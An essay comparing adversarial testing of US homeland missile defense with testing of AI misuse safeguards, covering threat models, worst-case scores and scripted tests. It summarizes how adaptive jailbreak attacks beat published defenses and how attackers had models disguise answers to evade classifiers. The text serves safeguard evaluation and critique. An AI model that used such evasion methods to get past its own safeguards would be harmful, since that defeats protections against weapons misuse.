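# Testing Safeguards Against Opponents Who Adapt: Lessons from Missile Defense and AI Defenses

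## Why an opponent changes what a test means

A safeguard is a measure meant to stop an opponent from causing a specified harm. Examples include a system that shoots down nuclear missiles and a filter that keeps an AI model from helping a user make a weapon. Adversarial testing means judging a safeguard by how well it holds up against someone trying to defeat it. Nobody wants to learn from a real attack whether a safeguard works, so the people responsible for it run tests, and other people dispute what the tests show.

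Missile defense and AI safeguards both face an adaptive adversary, an opponent who learns how a safeguard works and changes the attack to defeat it. In both fields, people dispute what a successful test shows. In the United States, the dispute over missile defense is decades old. The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2022, revised 2025) reports that the country has spent more than $400 billion (in 2020 dollars) on defenses against ballistic missiles since 1957, and concludes that none of the resulting systems had proven effective. The Missile Defense Agency, which runs the program, has carried out successful intercept tests, but critics question how closely those tests resembled an attack. The dispute over AI defenses is newer. A developer reports that a defense stopped nearly every attack in a test, and then someone designs new attacks with that defense in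 mind. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) got past 12 published defenses this way in *The Attacker Moves Second*.

### Hazards and opponents

Most safety engineering deals with hazards that do not react. Wind loads a bridge the same way whether or not the builder has strengthened the north side, and a bearing wears at the same rate however its maker tested it. Past storms are therefore a fair guide to future ones, and a bridge that survives a realistic sample of them will probably survive the next.

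*How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) shows how this reasoning fails when the danger comes from a person. Suppose a government's experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely, and the attacker learns of the ranking. The attacker skips the top two because the government may have prepared for them, skips the bottom two as unlikely to succeed, and carries out the one in the middle. Even if the experts judged the technical difficulty of every attack correctly, the two they ranked most likely now have a probability of zero, because the attacker used the ranking to choose.

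The order of moves matters because the defender has to commit first, by buying the interceptors or training the filter and putting it into service. The attacker then looks at the defense and chooses a plan. Brown and Cox give a numerical example. An attacker can try plan A, with a 30% chance of success, or plan B, with a 60% chance, and a success against an undefended target kills a million people. The defender can protect heavily against one plan, which cuts the deaths from a success to 100,000, or lightly against both, which cuts them to 200,000. On these figures the attacker should pick B, so the defender should protect heavily against B.

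Now suppose the attacker can find out for certain whether B would work before acting. There is a 60% chance that it would, in which case the attacker uses it, and a 40% chance that it would not, in which case the attacker turns to A. Guarding only B saves 540,000 lives on average (0.6 × 900,000), while splitting the protection saves 576,000 (0.6 × 800,000, plus 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000). The attacker's new knowledge changes the right defense, even though the defender knows no more than before.

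Other risk analysts have built the order of moves into their models. Parnell, Smith and Moxley (2010) proposed a model in which the defender acts, then the attacker, then the defender again. In the sequential game that Zhuang and Bier (2007) analyzed, a stronger defense can make the attacker ease off, because attacking is less worthwhile, or try harder, to make up for the lower chance of success. *Adaptation by Intelligent Adversaries to Defensive Measures* (Jackson, Frelinger and colleagues, 2018) lists ways an attacker can respond to a new defense: switch tactics or targets, hide from it, go around it, attack it directly, reorganize, or accept the losses. A test that repeats last year's attack covers only the last of these responses.

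### Average and worst-case performance

In a scripted test, the testers fix the attack beforehand, and the defender often knows some of its details. The AI equivalent is a static evaluation, which runs a defense against a fixed collection of known attacks. Many of these collections consist of jailbreaks, inputs that make an AI model give help it is meant to refuse. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), for example, grew out of a version that altered ordinary test prompts with known jailbreak techniques. Its standard prompts and scoring let developers compare one system or release with another, which is a good use of a fixed collection.

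What they measure is average performance. Write $s(a)$ for the probability that the safeguard stops attack $a$, and $w(a)$ for the share of the test set that $a$ makes up. Then

$$\text{average} = \sum_a w(a)\, s(a).$$

An opponent who gets to pick the attack cares about another number:

$$\text{worst case} = \min_{a \in A(b)} s(a),$$

where $A(b)$ is the set of all attacks that the opponent can mount within a budget $b$. The budget comes from the threat model, a statement of who the opponent is, what they want, and what knowledge, money, time and attempts they have. Some limit is necessary. An opponent with no limits at all could reach into the computer and alter the AI model itself, and no filter on its inputs would matter.

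Take an invented filter that stops 99% of attacks of type A, 99% of type B and 20% of type C. The test set is 50% A, 49% B and 1% C, so the filter's score is

$$0.50 \times 0.99 + 0.49 \times 0.99 + 0.01 \times 0.20 \approx 0.982,$$

and its developer reports 98%. An opponent who finds C faces a filter that stops 20% of attacks. The reported score is correct. It depends on a mix of attacks that the testers chose, though, and the opponent has no reason to keep to that mix.

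In a run of 1,000 test attacks, about 18 get through, ten of types A and B and eight of type C. A tester who counts only the total won't see that eight of the ten C attacks succeeded. The average is also a poor guide to repairs. Suppose the developer can either raise the block rate for A and B from 99% to 99.9% or raise the rate for C from 20% to 90%. The first repair would bring the average to 99.1% and the second to 98.9%, so a developer guided by the average would choose the first. The opponent's chance of success with C would then stay at 80% when it could have dropped to 10%. The average would be the right number if attacks arrived in the proportions of the test set, as they might from casual users copying tricks off the internet, but it is the wrong one when an opponent searches for weaknesses.

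The average is also easier to estimate than the worst case. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, note that a few hundred or a few thousand random cases are often enough to estimate an average, but that no such shortcut exists for the worst case. Their example is a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, but an adversary who searches for one may find it.

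The tester attacks as hard as possible and reports the best attack found. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) explained in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* that any particular attacker gives only a lower bound on the true risk, because a better attacker might do more damage. The gap can be large. With a stronger attack, they reduced one image-recognition defense's accuracy from 75% to below 10%. So although a successful attack proves that a safeguard has a hole, a failed one doesn't show whether the safeguard was strong or the attacker was weak.

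Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji (2026) provide a real counterpart to the invented filter in *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack*. They tested the same defenses twice, using 300 harmful tasks and two small AI models that anyone can download. In the static round, each defense met one fixed prompt per task. In the adaptive round, a second AI model wrote a prompt, read the reply, and revised the prompt, for up to ten tries. Their strongest defense marks the user's text as data that the model should not obey, adds a safety reminder, and then has the model reread its own answer for harm. On one of the models, Qwen, attackers beat this defense on 9.7% of tasks in the static round and 45.0% in the adaptive round. On the other, Llama, the static round ranked two of the weaker defenses in the wrong order, much as the 98% score would mislead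 the developer choosing repairs.

That rise came mostly from giving the attacker ten tries rather than from its cleverness. When Bayoumi and colleagues hid the replies from the attacker on a sample of 100 tasks and told it only that each attempt had failed, it still beat the layered defense on 41 of them. This is a reason to treat the number of attempts as part of the budget. The attacking model was also small, so 45.0% is better read as a lower bound.

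These percentages are attack success rates, a term that can mean either the share of attempts that get past a defense or the share of attack goals that an opponent reaches within the allowed attempts. A report has to specify which. If each attempt independently has a 5% chance of success, an opponent with ten attempts reaches the goal 40% of the time, so the same defense has a rate of 5% by the first measure and 40% by the second. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) contains both kinds of test: a fixed set of jailbreaks, scored by the share that the model refused, and a round against adaptive attackers, which the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of *n* attempts.

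Even a careful worst-case figure is usually an average over many cases. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) makes this point about image classifiers, where a result such as "90% robust accuracy" gives no information about the images that are easiest to attack. Similarly, a result of 45.0% across 300 harmful tasks doesn't show whether the 45% includes the particular task an opponent cares about.

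### How midcourse missile defense works

An intercontinental ballistic missile's flight has three phases. The rocket burns for three to five minutes. The warhead then coasts through space, for 20 to 30 minutes on a path from North Korea to the continental United States, and falls back through the atmosphere in about a minute. The middle phase gives a defender the most time, and the main US system, Ground-based Midcourse Defense, tries to intercept warheads during that phase. As of 2025, it had 44 interceptors, 40 in Alaska and four in California.

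The American Physical Society panel described an intercept step by step. Infrared satellites and forward radars detect the launch within a minute. Once the last engine stops, the missile releases its warhead along with a cloud of other objects, including the spent final stage, insulation, fragments, and perhaps decoys. Large ground radars track the cloud, and the system uses their data to predict a meeting point and launch one or more interceptors toward it. Each interceptor releases a kill vehicle 1.4 meters long, which destroys the warhead by colliding with it. The kill vehicle's onboard computer compares infrared sensor readings with stored data on how the warhead should look, adds any data from the ground radars, and selects one object. The kill vehicle then steers into that object's path. Afterward, the system uses radar and satellite sensors to check whether it hit the warhead.

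The hard part is discrimination, the engineers' term for telling the real warhead apart from decoys and debris. Inside the atmosphere, air drag separates light objects from heavy ones. In space, without drag, a balloon of metal-coated plastic follows the same path as a nuclear warhead, and the warhead, about a meter long, can look much like the objects around it to radar and infrared sensors. An attacker can release many balloons that imitate the warhead, or put the warhead inside a balloon so that it looks like the decoys. A countermeasure is anything an attacker adds or changes to defeat a missile defense, such as decoys, jamming or maneuvers, and the defender is unlikely to have detailed information about it beforehand.

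Firing more interceptors helps only if they don't all fail for the same reason. If each has a 50% chance of hitting and the misses are independent, four shots give a 94% chance of at least one hit. But if all four kill vehicles home in on the same balloon instead of the warhead, all four miss. The supply of interceptors is also limited. The panel expected the defense to fire four or five at every object it could not rule out, and at four per object, 44 interceptors cover 11 objects.

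### How AI services block misuse

A company that offers an AI assistant normally combines several safeguards. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a plausible combination for a hypothetical developer. The first safeguard is refusal training, which teaches the model to decline requests that could help someone cause large-scale harm. The developer also uses classifiers, which are separate models that block any input or output they label as forbidden. An input classifier checks each request before the assistant receives it, and an output classifier checks the request and answer together before the user sees anything.

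A monitor watches users, or an AI's own behavior, often over many interactions, and flags suspicious activity. In the hypothetical stack, a user who keeps making suspicious requests gets a suspension, then a warning, then a ban, and identity checks make it hard to return under another name. The developer also pays for reports of new jailbreaks and retrains the assistant and classifiers on them. Actual practice is similar. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) lists model refusals, classifiers and offline detection as the layers around GPT-6 Astra, with stricter refusals for accounts the company rates as higher risk.

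Classifiers use computing power and sometimes block harmless questions, so a developer cannot simply make them stricter. Anthropic's first generation cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4% but used 23.7% more computing power. Attackers then found ways to have the model disguise its answers so that they looked innocent to a classifier that read them without the question. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes Anthropic's replacement, which runs a lightweight check on the model's internal activity in every exchange and passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger external classifier that reads both the question and the answer. The new system adds about 1% to the computing power used. Stacking safeguards, like firing several interceptors, works only if they do not all fail for the same reason, and Anthropic found that the internal check and the external classifier tended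 to catch different things.

Developers most fear a universal jailbreak, a single method that works across nearly all forbidden requests of a given kind. Someone trying to build a weapon needs answers to a long series of questions, so a method that works for only one of them is of limited use. Prompt injection is a separate problem, in which the user is the victim. An outsider hides instructions in material that an AI system reads, such as a web page or an email, to make the system act against the user's wishes.

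A developer tests its safeguards with a red team, people or programs assigned to play the opponent and defeat them. The results may go into a safety case, a structured argument that risk in a given setting is below a stated level, with evidence for each claim.

### Where the comparison is weak

Missile tests are rare and expensive. In fiscal 2019 the Missile Defense Agency fired two interceptors at a single target in a test called FTG-11, which cost $210.2 million according to *Missile Defense*, an audit by the Government Accountability Office. That figure excludes the interceptors, which cost about $70 million each, bringing the total to about $350 million. The agency carried out two of the seven flight tests it had planned for the year, plus eight it added later, most of them cheaper. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Shielded from Oversight appendix 7* (2016) says that confidence in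 the system's reliability would require dozens of intercept tests, and calls that many economically infeasible. By contrast, Anthropic's testers made 198,000 attempts on the new classifiers in about 1,700 hours of work, or roughly one every 30 seconds.

Repairs differ about as much between missile defense and AI. When a design problem appeared in a new interceptor already in production, the cost of the flight tests to confirm its capability rose from $236 million to about $1 billion, Defense Daily reported, citing another GAO audit. The hypothetical developer in Clymer and colleagues updates its models every 24 hours. Anthropic keeps a set of rapid-response options for new jailbreaks, and OpenAI has a response program that runs around the clock. An AI defense may therefore change within a day of being broken. That is good for users, but it means that test results, including favorable ones,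 quickly become out of date.

The opponents also learn in different ways. A person attacking an AI service can practice on the live system, through the same interface as any customer, and read each reply, though the attempts leave traces that a monitor may detect. A state cannot fire trial missiles at Alaska to see which decoys work. It has to experiment at home, where foreign sensors may be watching its flight tests. The American Physical Society panel thought, however, that ground facilities might be enough to test some countermeasures unobserved, including the balloon that hides a warhead.

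Missile defenses and AI safeguards also differ in how much failure is acceptable. One nuclear warhead over a large city could kill a million people, so a missile defense gives decisive protection only when it is nearly perfect. An AI developer can sometimes accept an imperfect safeguard if getting past it takes more time and skill than the attackers the developer is worried about are willing to put in. A missile defense that let through 45% of warheads would be close to useless against a salvo of ten. If 45% of attacks got past an AI service's safeguards, the failure could be serious or tolerable, depending on what the attackers got out of the model and how long it took them.

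## Specifying the opponent the safeguard must stop

Nobody can test the claim "the safeguard works". If a red team gets past the safeguard, its owner can answer that no real attacker would have tried so hard. If the red team fails, a critic can answer that a real attacker would have tried harder. A threat model settles that argument before the test begins, and the same questions apply to missile defenses and AI services:

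| Question | AI service | Missile defense |
|---|---|---|
| What harm? | Useful help with making a weapon | A nuclear warhead reaching a city |
| Which opponent? | A student, a criminal group or a state | A state with a few missiles, or one with hundreds |
| What do they know of the design? | Published papers, or every detail | Published sensor designs, or stolen secrets as well |
| What access do they have? | A customer account, or a copy of the model | Their own test ranges, but no practice against the real system |
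| How much money and time? | Hours to months, often with little money | Years, and a national budget |
| How many attempts? | Thousands of prompts, until the company closes the account | The missiles in one attack |
| Do attackers share? | Someone posts a jailbreak online | One state sells decoy technology to another |

Suppose a developer claims that a particular attacker has at most a 5% chance of getting its service to write working ransomware. The attacker is one person with a year of programming experience, a customer account, $1,000 and 100 hours, who has read everything published about the service's filters. A tester can check the claim by paying 20 such people to try and counting how many succeed. If four do, the claim is probably false, because at a true rate of 5%, four or more would succeed less than 2% of the time.

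The claim still has a gap because it covers only one person working alone. If 50 such people try independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is $1 - 0.95^{50}$, or about 92%. The others benefit only if someone who succeeds shares the method, and posting it online makes it available to anyone who looks.

### The AI Security Institute's five steps

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, tests advanced AI models and the safeguards around them. The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* (2025) recommends that developers work through five steps:

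1. State the requirements. The developer turns its policies into statements about the safeguards. A rule that users may not carry out malicious cyberattacks with the model becomes a requirement that the safeguards prevent them from doing so. The Institute suggests naming the threat actors and any assumptions at this point.
2. Write a safeguards plan. System safeguards stop a person who has access from getting harmful help, access safeguards keep dangerous people out altogether, and maintenance safeguards keep the other two working over time. The Institute leaves theft of the model itself to a separate effort.
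3. Gather evidence. This can include red-team exercises, static evaluations and automated attacks. The Institute wants outsiders to produce some of the evidence or to assess what the developer has produced.
4. Plan regular reassessments, because new jailbreaks appear after release.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are enough, and write down why. The Institute would like third parties to review the reasoning, and favors publishing it, with redactions if necessary.

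Setting the requirements first helps, because a developer who names the opponent only after seeing the results can pick one the safeguard happened to stop. But the Institute treats threat actors as a valuable addition to a requirement, though they are closer to its core. The sample requirement about cyberattacks doesn't limit who attacks or for how long, so a single success by anyone would violate it. The choice of evidence in step three also depends on the opponent, since a static evaluation covers only people who copy known jailbreaks.

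### What the attacker can see

Researchers who attack AI defenses usually state how much of the system the attacker can see. Nasr and colleagues, who got past 12 published defenses, distinguished three levels.

An attacker with full access to the internals, often called white-box access, has the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behavior. The attacker can calculate how a small change to the input would shift the output, and so can work toward a forbidden answer without guessing. An attacker who gets only output scores sees the probabilities that the model assigns to possible next words. Even when the model refuses, these scores show whether the last change made it slightly more likely to comply. An attacker who gets only the finished replies, like most customers of a commercial service, has to judge from their wording whether the attack is working. Some attackers get even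 less information. Bayoumi and colleagues, for example, told their attacker only that each attempt had failed.

Testers often give themselves more access than any outsider will have, to find the worst case faster. If a competent team with full access can't break the safeguard, that is better evidence that it works than the same result from a team using a customer account. But if the team succeeds, the developer still doesn't know how long a customer would need to find the same weakness.

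Full access is the realistic assumption for a model anyone can download. Someone with a copy can also remove the classifiers and retrain the model until it stops refusing. A test that shows the attacker only the finished replies therefore measures the safeguard against the wrong opponent.

### Kerckhoffs's principle

Having access to a running system is different from knowing how its designers built it. In 1883 the linguist and cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knew everything about it except the key. Security engineers now apply this idea well beyond ciphers and assume that the opponent knows the design. Carlini and colleagues recommend making the same assumption when testing AI defenses.

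The main argument for assuming that the opponent knows the design is that designs leak and take a long time to replace. An army can change a cryptographic key in minutes, but a new interceptor takes years. If a safeguard passed its tests only because the attackers didn't know the design, the results are no longer valid once the design leaks, and the defender may not know that it has leaked.

In *Countermeasures*, eleven physicists and engineers (Sessler, Cornwall and colleagues, 2000) reasoned this way about the planned national missile defense, the forerunner of today's Ground-based Midcourse Defense. They used only published information to work out how an attacker could defeat the system, and warned that any real attacker would do a similar but far more sophisticated analysis. The US Intelligence Community's *Foreign Missile Developments and the Ballistic Missile Threat to the United States*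 (1999) also gave reason to expect leaks, because it assessed that China, Iran and others were trying to collect US missile information.

Breaking Defense's *No US missile defense system proven capable against 'realistic' ICBM threats* reports that missile defense officials have long replied that outside studies rely on data that is outdated and, because of classification, inaccurate. They may well be right about particular figures. But if the system performs better than those studies suggest because of secret details, that advantage lasts only as long as the attacker doesn't know them.

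AI defenses fit the principle less neatly, because they have nothing quite like a key. A company can keep its classifier's parameters secret, but it can't quickly replace them with an unrelated set. A retrained classifier may miss many of the same attacks.

The principle is also harder to defend when the real opponent is a novice. A student with a customer account doesn't know how the company trained its filters and may give up after a weekend. A specialist team with the design documents will do much better, and a developer who assumes the student will succeed as often as the team will overstate the risk. That mistake can lead to stricter filters that block more harmless questions. Secrecy also forces attackers to spend more time, which a threat model ought to count.

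I find that sharing weakens this objection considerably, since a novice can copy a jailbreak that an expert found.

A developer that relies on novices not knowing how to bypass its safeguard needs evidence that it finds and closes published jailbreaks before many people use them. To measure how much it depends on secrecy, the developer can run two red teams on the same budget and give only one of them the design documents. The difference between their results estimates how much protection secrecy adds, and the informed team's result shows how much protection the developer can still count on after a leak.

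### Two bounded claims

The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) judges whether US weapons work under realistic conditions. *Missile Defense System (MDS)*, a chapter of DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), contains its latest assessment of the homeland system, Ground-based Midcourse Defense. It credits the system with a demonstrated capability to defend the homeland from "a small number of ballistic missile threats employing simple countermeasures". This finding applies only to missiles with ranges above 3,000 kilometers, and only when the full network of sensors supports the defense.

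This is much better than "the system works", but it leaves a lot unspecified. The office gives no figure for "a small number". The American Physical Society panel considered attacks with one missile and with ten. If ten missiles each released one convincing decoy, the defense would face 20 objects, and at four interceptors per object it could cover only 11. The office also gives no probability of success, so a "capability to defend" could mean stopping nine warheads in ten or five in ten.

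The condition about sensors excludes an opponent who starts by attacking the radars, some of which are within reach of North Korea's shorter-range missiles. Cyberattack is another gap, and DOT&E acknowledges that nobody has rigorously tested the whole missile defense system against it in realistic settings. The range is also loosely specified, because the claim includes slower missiles that don't exceed the 5,500 kilometers the 1999 intelligence estimate requires for an intercontinental missile.

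"Simple" is the hardest word to interpret because the public chapter does not define it. According to the American Physical Society panel, DOT&E and the Missile Defense Agency define complex countermeasures as the "use of target dynamics and penetration aids". Target dynamics are the target's motion, and penetration aids are devices that help a warhead get through. However, the US Intelligence Community listed "simple (balloon) decoys" among the technologies that a new missile state could use to develop penetration aids. A balloon decoy described as simple in the intelligence estimate might therefore count as a complex countermeasure in a test plan.

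The office's wording used to be weaker. In an earlier annual report, quoted by the news site Alert 5, the office credited the system with only "a limited capability" against small numbers of simple missiles from North Korea or Iran. In May 2017 the system intercepted a target of intercontinental range for the first time, and a Pentagon memo the following month raised the assessment, ExecutiveGov reported, citing Reuters. The annual report that CSIS's *DoD Report* describes uses the newer wording, which refers to "a small number" of missiles and "simple countermeasures" and omits the word "limited" and the names of the two countries.

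DOT&E repeated the formula for fiscal 2022, 2023 and 2024, and only reordered two phrases for 2025. The surrounding text has changed more. The 2022 chapter also included a broader sentence crediting the wider missile defense system with "a measured capability" against "a rogue nation's missile attack", which is missing from the 2023 and 2025 chapters. When the physicists published their criticism in 2022, the Missile Defense Agency responded by citing a DOT&E report that contained the same broad sentence.

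The latest chapter also makes a more precise claim look less likely. The Missile Defense Agency had been developing a simulation of the whole system, but removed its funding in fiscal 2024 and did not restore it in 2025. DOT&E states that nobody can fully assess the system's effectiveness without such a tool.

Anthropic's claim about its classifiers has different limits. The company aims the classifiers mainly at less skilled attackers. When it first applied its stricter protections to a model, in May 2025, its policy described the danger as significant help to people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, in making and using chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

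An expert may need help with only one step. A filter that stops a novice somewhere in a series of 50 questions could still let through the one answer an expert needs, so a good result against novices is weak evidence that the filter would stop experts. The claim also doesn't cover states that could steal the model and run it without filters. The line between skilled and unskilled attackers is also blurry, because attackers can get skilled help from other people or from software, such as the small AI model that Bayoumi and colleagues used as their attacker.

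### Who can build a good decoy?

For missile defense, the most disputed part of the threat model is whether a state that can build a long-range missile can also build decoys good enough to fool the defense. In 2003, the year before the system's planned deployment, the Pentagon contended that near-term foes probably could not build such decoys, as Boese reported in *Study Casts Doubt on Boost-Phase Missile Defense*. It also planned to counter decoys by adding defenses that destroy a missile while its engines are still burning, before it can release any. The American Physical Society estimated that year that such defenses were a decade away. Its panel reported in the 2025 revision of a later study that no such defenses existed.

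The 1999 intelligence estimate fits poorly with the Pentagon's position. Its analysts judged that countries such as North Korea, Iran and Iraq would probably begin with readily available technology, including balloon decoys and low-power jammers, and could have countermeasures based on it by the time they flight-tested their missiles. Russia and China had developed many countermeasures and were probably willing to sell the technology. However, the estimate said that these countries "could" have countermeasures by then, not that they would, and the US Intelligence Community noted that some of its analysts thought such language gave too much credence to developments that might prove implausible.

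The estimate also shows how little a defender may know in advance. In 1998 North Korea launched a rocket with a third stage that US intelligence had not known about. The analysts concluded that they were better at warning of a missile program than at describing the missile it would produce. A decoy is smaller and easier to hide, so it should be even harder to describe.

Sessler and colleagues went further than the intelligence analysts and concluded that any country able to deploy a long-range missile could also deploy countermeasures that would defeat the planned system. Their premise was that a country's missiles and countermeasures should reflect the same level of technical ability, as a member of the group explained in the Nautilus Institute's *Countermeasures to the Proposed US National Missile Defense System*. Since a country may develop countermeasures unobserved, the analyst has to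 consider what it could build as well as what anyone has seen it build.

Uzi Rubin, a former head of Israel's missile defense program, wrote the most useful critique. His team checked some of the physicists' key calculations and found them correct, so the disagreement was about assumptions. Rubin objected that the physicists had put no upper limit on the attacker's skill, and that their countermeasures were easy to imagine but hard to design, test and fit to a crude missile. He also thought they had assumed the defense would stay as planned while the attacker kept inventing.

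*Response to Uzi Rubin's "Comments on the UCS Report on Countermeasures"* (Dietz, Fetter and colleagues, 2000) specifies the attacker it assumes. The attacker can build a multi-stage missile that carries 1,000 kilograms, guide it well enough to hit a large city, and protect a compact warhead from the heat of reentry. The attacker also has the technologies on the intelligence community's list. The paper argues that the difficulty of building a countermeasure should be judged against that of building the missile and warhead, which the attacker has already managed. It adds that the United States would need years to develop and test new hardware to improve the defense, and that its relative openness would give the attacker time to prepare a response.

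The physicists have the stronger argument about capability. A country that can build an intercontinental missile and a nuclear warhead could probably build a convincing balloon eventually. Rubin's point about engineering has some merit, because equipment that has never flown often fails on its first flight. That risk should worry the attacker, but the defender can't rely on it much.

North Korea's behavior since then partly supports the physicists. The American Physical Society panel describes tests of maneuvering warheads on shorter-range missiles and a June 2024 launch that, according to North Korea, carried three warheads and a decoy. South Korean video suggests this launch failed, and North Korea has not demonstrated such countermeasures in a long-range missile test. It is clearly spending money on countermeasures, but there is no public evidence of how good its decoys are.

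The assumption about decoys determines how much an intercept test is worth. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the defense stops 90% of warheads that travel with poor decoys and 10% of those that travel with good ones. If $q$ is the probability that the opponent has good decoys, the chance of stopping a warhead is

$$0.9(1-q) + 0.1q = 0.9 - 0.8q.$$

The defense stops 82% of warheads if $q$ is 10%, but only 18% if $q$ is 90%. Another successful test against poor decoys makes the 90% interception rate against them more certain but does not change $q$.

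This is why people can agree on what happened in a test but disagree about whether it was realistic. After the 2017 intercept, the Missile Defense Agency's director, Vice Admiral Jim Syring, said the test had replicated a real threat that worried the agency, according to Defense Daily's *Missile Defense Head Explains Test Success, Relation To Realistic Threat*. An agency spokesman later told Breaking Defense that two tests since 2017 had been "operationally realistic" and that the targets had used countermeasures. The American Physical Society panel replied, in effect, that the countermeasures were too easy, since no flight test of the system had included complex ones as of 2021. The agency's description is fair if North Korea can build only poor decoys, but if it can build good ones, the tests left out the hardest part of the job.

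Testers can make some progress without settling what North Korea can build. DOT&E reports that adversaries are developing threats faster than the agency can develop targets and models to represent them. It recommends "parametric" threats, which testers can vary step by step. At least in ground tests and simulations, testers could vary a decoy this way, making it resemble the warhead more and more closely, and report the point at which the defense starts to fail. Intelligence analysts could then argue about whether a given country can build a decoy that good.

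## Checking how far a test was scripted: US homeland missile defense

Easy decoys are only one of the things that can make an intercept test unrealistic. The target may fly much like a real warhead, for example, while the crew knows in advance roughly when and where it will appear. Four questions help to check how far a test was scripted:

1. What did the defender know beforehand? A country under attack would probably not know the launch time, the flight path or how the decoys look. A crew that knows these things has an easier job.
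2. Who chose the attack? The people who build a defense usually know which attacks it handles well. If they also choose the target, and their budget depends on a hit, they have a reason to avoid the others.
3. Which conditions did the testers exclude? For missile defense these might be darkness, jamming, good decoys or several missiles at once.
4. What would have counted as failure? Unless someone writes this down beforehand, the organizers can decide it after they know the result.

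The same questions apply to AI safeguards. A filter's 99% block rate on a public collection of jailbreaks means little if the developer trained the filter on that collection. Engineers often have good reasons to script a test heavily, and the questions matter most when someone uses the result to support a claim about a real attack.

### 1984: a genuine hit on an easier target

On June 10, 1984, the US Army became the first to hit a mock warhead in space with an interceptor, after three earlier attempts had missed. The tests were part of a program called the Homing Overlay Experiment. Minuteman missiles carried the targets from California toward Kwajalein Atoll in the Pacific. The interceptor took off from Kwajalein, found the target with an infrared sensor, and unfolded a frame about four meters across to make a collision more likely.

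Nine years later, the *New York Times* reported claims by former officials that the Pentagon had rigged the successful test. GAO's 1994 report, *Records Indicate Deception Program Did Not Affect 1984 Test Results*, confirmed that the Pentagon had planned to deceive the Soviet Union during the early flights. If an interceptor narrowly missed, explosives would destroy the target so that Soviet observers would think they had seen a hit. The early interceptors missed by too much for this to look convincing, and the Pentagon dropped the plan before the fourth flight. But GAO concluded that the interceptor's own infrared sensor had guided it to the target in 1984.

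But the investigators also found that the Army had made the target easier to see. It heated the target before launch and had it fly side-on. Together, these changes more than doubled the target's infrared signal compared with the realistic target first proposed. GAO thought this was reasonable for an experiment of that kind. However, the Pentagon had not told Congress about the changes, so a member who heard only that the interceptor had hit a warhead could not have known that a Soviet warhead would be harder to find.

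The plan to fool Moscow also shows that a test can have more than one audience. According to the Missile Defense Agency's *Test and Targets*, one purpose of testing is still to send other countries a "very credible message" that the United States can defeat their missiles. A public failure would undermine that message. The American Physical Society panel thought the high value placed on success discouraged the agency from testing more often or making the tests harder.

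### 1997: a sensor flight and a disputed claim

In the 1990s Boeing and its subcontractor TRW were competing to supply the kill vehicle for a national missile defense. In June 1997 their sensor flew past a mock warhead and a set of decoys in a test called IFT-1A. The test, which did not include an intercept attempt, was intended largely to check the sensor (Gronlund, Wright and Young, 2001, *An Assessment of the Intercept Test Program*). TRW then ran the recorded data through its software for telling warheads from decoys, and the contractors reported that it had picked out the warhead.

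Nira Schwartz, an engineer who had worked on the software until TRW dismissed her in 1996, accused the company of misrepresenting how well it worked. GAO's 2002 report on the flight, *Review of Results and Limitations of an Early National Missile Defense Flight Test*, found that the contractors had disclosed the main problems to the government, but in stages, between August 1997 and April 1998. One problem was that the sensor had often detected objects where there were none. The last disclosure undercut the most important claim, that the software could pick out the warhead. It had done so in an analysis that used only about a third of the target signals collected during the flight.

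A team of scientists had meanwhile reviewed the software for the Pentagon. They found weaknesses but judged the software well designed and predicted that it would succeed in an intercept test if the target objects behaved as expected. GAO pointed out that the team had neither processed the raw data nor developed its own reference data. The team therefore could not determine whether TRW's claim about the flight was true.

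These findings show how much the claimed success depended on prior knowledge, though they do not establish the fraud that Schwartz alleged. The software compared the sensor's readings with reference data on how each object should look, and an opponent's decoys may not match any data the defender has. The fielded system does not use Boeing's kill vehicle, since the program chose Raytheon's in 1998, but the intercept tests also depended on prior knowledge in this way. The program manager also reduced the number of decoys planned for those tests, on the advice of an independent panel.

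### The first intercept tests

The first four intercept tests of what became Ground-based Midcourse Defense took place between October 1999 and July 2001. Gronlund and colleagues describe them as essentially repeats of one another, with more parts of the system involved each time. In each test, a missile from California flew about 7,500 kilometers toward Kwajalein and released a mock warhead and a round balloon. The flight paths, the intended collision point and the time of day were always the same.

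The testers also gave the defense advance information about how each object would look. The decoy, a balloon 1.7 to 2.2 meters across, gave off far more infrared than the warhead, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Shielded from Oversight* (2016), so the kill vehicle could easily tell them apart by brightness.

The warhead also helped the defense find it by reporting its position early in its flight, using a satellite-navigation receiver and a radio beacon. Planners needed this because no available radar could supply such precise data early enough. In the first test, the interceptor flew to a preset point. In later tests, the system used the warhead's signals to decide when and where to launch the interceptor. The kill vehicle still had to find the warhead with its own infrared sensor and steer into it, so some critics are wrong to think the beacon guided it all the way to the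 collision. But the kill vehicle started on a path almost straight at the warhead and had little steering to do. It also approached at as little as half the speed of a real interceptor, because the system's intended booster wasn't ready.

In the first test, the kill vehicle initially pointed the wrong way and couldn't find the warhead. It found the bright balloon decoy, began to home in on it, then detected the warhead nearby and hit that instead. The decoy had helped it find the warhead. DOT&E first wrote that the kill vehicle might not have hit the warhead without the balloon, and later that it would probably have found the warhead anyway, by way of the rocket stage that had released it.

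The fourth test, in July 2001, was the second to succeed. Senator Trent Lott said afterward, "They hit a bullet with a bullet, and it does work." The engineers had hit a small, fast object in space, which is very difficult. Gronlund and colleagues acknowledged this and said the tests' limitations might be appropriate for an early program, but they objected to others citing the tests as evidence that the system was ready to deploy.

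### Twenty attempts

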